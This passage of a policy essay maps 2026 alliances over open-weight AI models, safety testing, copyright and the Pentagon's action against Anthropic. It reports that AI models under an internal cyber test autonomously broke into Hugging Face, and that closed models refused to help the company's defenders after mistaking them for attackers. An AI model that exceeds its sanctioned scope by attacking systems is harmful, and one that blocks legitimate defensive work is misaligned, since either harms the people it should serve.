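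The lobbying had some effect. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers of open models. After the industry protested, they turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. The framework left the treatment of Chinese models unsettled.

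American developers of open models had therefore won most of what they asked for, while Chinese developers had gained only a delay.

### The groups that did not sign

Only two of the 23 organisations behind the March 2024 letter, Mozilla and EleutherAI, appear on the August 2026 list. Creative Commons, EFF, the Open Source Initiative, CDT, Public Knowledge, Ai2 and Library Futures are not on it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the Internet Archive, the American Library Association and all other library groups are also absent.

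None of these groups appears to have said why it didn't sign. Their absence isn't evidence that they favour restrictions, since the Open Source Initiative separately opposed limits on Chinese open-weight models that month and EFF had argued against release limits in June. Most of the signatories were businesses, and the organisers may never have asked these groups. In Anthropic's case, though, Amodei publicly explained what he disagreed with.

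The two letters also make rather different cases. The 2024 letter argued that open models help researchers and journalists check AI systems for discrimination, and help regulators enforce laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. The 2026 letter mentions none of these and is mostly about competition, customers' control over their own systems and American leadership.

Mozilla's Krikorian wrote that Mozilla was "a very different company" from many of the other signatories, but signed because it believed in the letter's spirit and substance, especially the claim that openness may be an important path to safety. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) made a similar argument based on long experience with open-source security, and added that openness doesn't guarantee trust without testing, safeguards and human oversight. A company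 such as Palantir could sign the same letter for commercial reasons.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, NVIDIA and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which builds and shares open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. The Linux Foundation and Hugging Face were founding partners. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* has a longer list that includes Mozilla and EleutherAI, which weren't among the first 37. The New York Times later counted more than 230 members.

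The alliance asks its members for working software as well as signatures. NVIDIA contributed a framework that makes it easier to test and trace what an AI agent does. Hugging Face had already given the open-source community Safetensors, a file format that lets people load a model's weights without the risk of running hidden code. Tools like these are useful whether or not governments restrict weights, so safety researchers have little reason to object to them.

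The alliance's main argument for open weights comes from a break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the break-in involved models it was running on an internal test of cyber abilities, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that two of these models hacked Hugging Face autonomously. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because they misidentified the staff as attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

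This is good evidence that filters on closed models can fail the people who most need help, and that a defender benefits from having a model no outside company can switch off. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that the attack involved no open weights, so keeping models closed had not prevented it. But the incident doesn't show that every capable model should be public. Special access for approved defenders, like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, might have met the same need if the developer had included Hugging Face. The staff also managed with GLM-5.2, so the case for publishing more dangerous models needs other evidence.

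### EFF and Anthropic against the Pentagon

EFF criticises Anthropic's warnings about its own models and opposes most limits on releasing them, but it has helped the company in court. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label bars the government and its contractors from using Anthropic's products on government projects.

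EFF joined several briefs supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in California. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that defends speakers of any political view, led the June brief (FIRE, 2026), which EFF joined along with the libertarian Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and an association of First Amendment lawyers. The groups argued that Anthropic's decisions about what Claude will say or refuse are themselves protected expression. They also argued that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would be unconstitutional whether or not Claude's answers are protected.

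The judge accepted the second argument and found unlawful retaliation. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomed the ruling but noted that it left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech. EFF also argued that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on contract talks between generals and an AI company, and asked Congress to legislate.

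The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and CDT, which had co-led the 2024 openness letter, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in a parallel case in Washington. That case had the opposite outcome. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court upheld a designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Technology trade groups, including TechNet, also filed a brief in California.

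These groups share a fear of what the government could do to the next company that refuses, so they can work together without agreeing about AI safety. Their alliance could become awkward for Anthropic. If courts accepted that a developer's safeguards are protected speech, a company with weaker safeguards could use the same argument against a law requiring stronger ones. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and a law giving it that power would probably face a similar challenge. The ruling on retaliation doesn't create this problem, because a testing law that applied to every developer would not punish anyone for speaking.

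### Performers, safety campaigners and copyright

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety group that campaigns against uncontrolled advanced AI, also lists it as a supporter of its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. The other supporting organisations include a teachers' union, the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with a warning about a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs.

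Performers and safety researchers fear different things, but both want governments to be able to slow or stop powerful companies. SB 1047 dealt with weapons and infrastructure and would not have protected an actor's voice. The performers' union still gained an ally against the same companies, and safety campaigners gained well-known supporters whom legislators might listen to. Authors' organisations have been less visible in this alliance. When SB 1047's sponsors listed its supporters after the veto, they named no authors' guild.

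PauseAI, a safety group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, has suggested banning training on copyrighted material, partly because a ban would delay progress towards superintelligence. None of the larger coalitions seems to have taken up the idea. Supporting it would put safety campaigners in conflict with the library groups that defend text mining, and the ban would restrict the small models that researchers study as well as the large ones that worry PauseAI.

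### Where the groups stand

The table sets the main groups against five issues. "None apparent" means that a group seems to have taken no public position.

| Group | Limits on open weights | Copying works for training | Transparency | Safety testing | Pentagon's action against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Opposes broad limits | None apparent | Wants more of it from all developers | Supports independent testing | None apparent |
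| EFF | Opposes broad limits, but accepts that narrow ones may prove justified | Defends it as fair use | Signed the 2024 letter in favour | Signed the 2024 letter, which asks for better standards | Backed Anthropic in court |
| Creative Commons | Signed the 2024 letter against broad limits | Allows it, but wants terms for bulk access | Signed the 2024 letter in favour | Signed the 2024 letter | None apparent |
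| US library associations | None apparent | Defend it as fair use | ARL criticised a bill that would make developers report works used | None apparent | None apparent |
| NVIDIA | Opposes "premature" limits | None apparent | Argues that open weights provide it | Wants shared testing tools | None apparent |
| Anthropic | Opposes a general ban, but wants a power to block dangerous models | Defends it as fair use | Proposed disclosure rules for large developers | Wants it to be mandatory | Sued the government |
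| SAG-AFTRA | Backed SB 1047, which covered open and closed models | Wants consent and pay for performers | None apparent | Backed SB 1047's requirements | None apparent |

A group's view of open weights is a poor predictor of its other views. EFF and Anthropic disagree about blocking releases but agree about training and the Pentagon. SAG-AFTRA sided with Anthropic on SB 1047 but opposes the company on training. Testing has the widest support, mostly because the groups haven't had to agree on what should happen when a model fails.

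### Are openness and safety a cover for business?

Critics make this charge against both sides. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the July dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". According to The Decoder, he saw it as mostly about money and market power, with security as an afterthought.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and a ban on cheap Chinese alternatives would help both companies. The Times reported that they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Amodei's denial is compatible with the report, since the measures he openly asks for would restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. Mishcon de Reya is right that part of Anthropic's case concerns which country should have powerful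 AI, and a reader can reject that part while accepting the argument about biological weapons.

Amodei publicly opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, even though that measure would protect Anthropic the most. Anthropic also judged SB 1047 good on balance, though the company would have had to obey it, and gave up Pentagon business over surveillance and weapons. These choices don't prove good faith, because a reputation for caution also attracts customers, but they go beyond what a company would need to do if safety were only a cover.

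The companies defending open weights also have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Cheaper models increase demand for both, and the signers of the July letter ask the government to expand access to computing. Signing it required little of OpenAI and Google, because they could still keep the weights of their best models closed, as both do. A signature is much weaker evidence of commitment to openness than publishing a model with its data, as Ai2 and EleutherAI do.

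Financial ties don't always match the sides that organizations take. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have all invested in Anthropic, and all signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. That is a good reason to check whether Mozilla's position follows Google's, but Mozilla was defending open models in 2023, well before the two signed anything together. Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047 and later supported Anthropic in court, describes itself as a tech-industry coalition and publishes a list of its partners. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, another group promoting open AI, whose members include Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

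Opponents of SB 1047 made similar claims about its sponsors. The newsletter From the New World linked the Center for AI Safety to Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, three wealthy donors from the effective altruism movement. The newsletter author's organisation welcomed the veto, so this is an opponent's account. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't explain why actors, ironworkers and a women's organisation supported the bill.

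Some of the arguments also have supporters with less to gain. Thirty economists, including Susan Athey, David Autor and Claudia Goldin, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which predicts that open models will bring more competition and lower costs. The Mozilla Foundation helped to convene the economists, who acknowledged "vigorous debate" about misuse and did not claim to settle it. Michael Frank of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the other side in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He names Anthropic and security analysts at think tanks as the main opponents of open models, and calls fear of catastrophe from language models a niche view in Silicon Valley. The 1,324 employees who asked for tools to pace AI development weren't writing about open weights, but they make it hard to call worry about the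 technology niche, and many of them work for companies that signed in support of NVIDIA's position.
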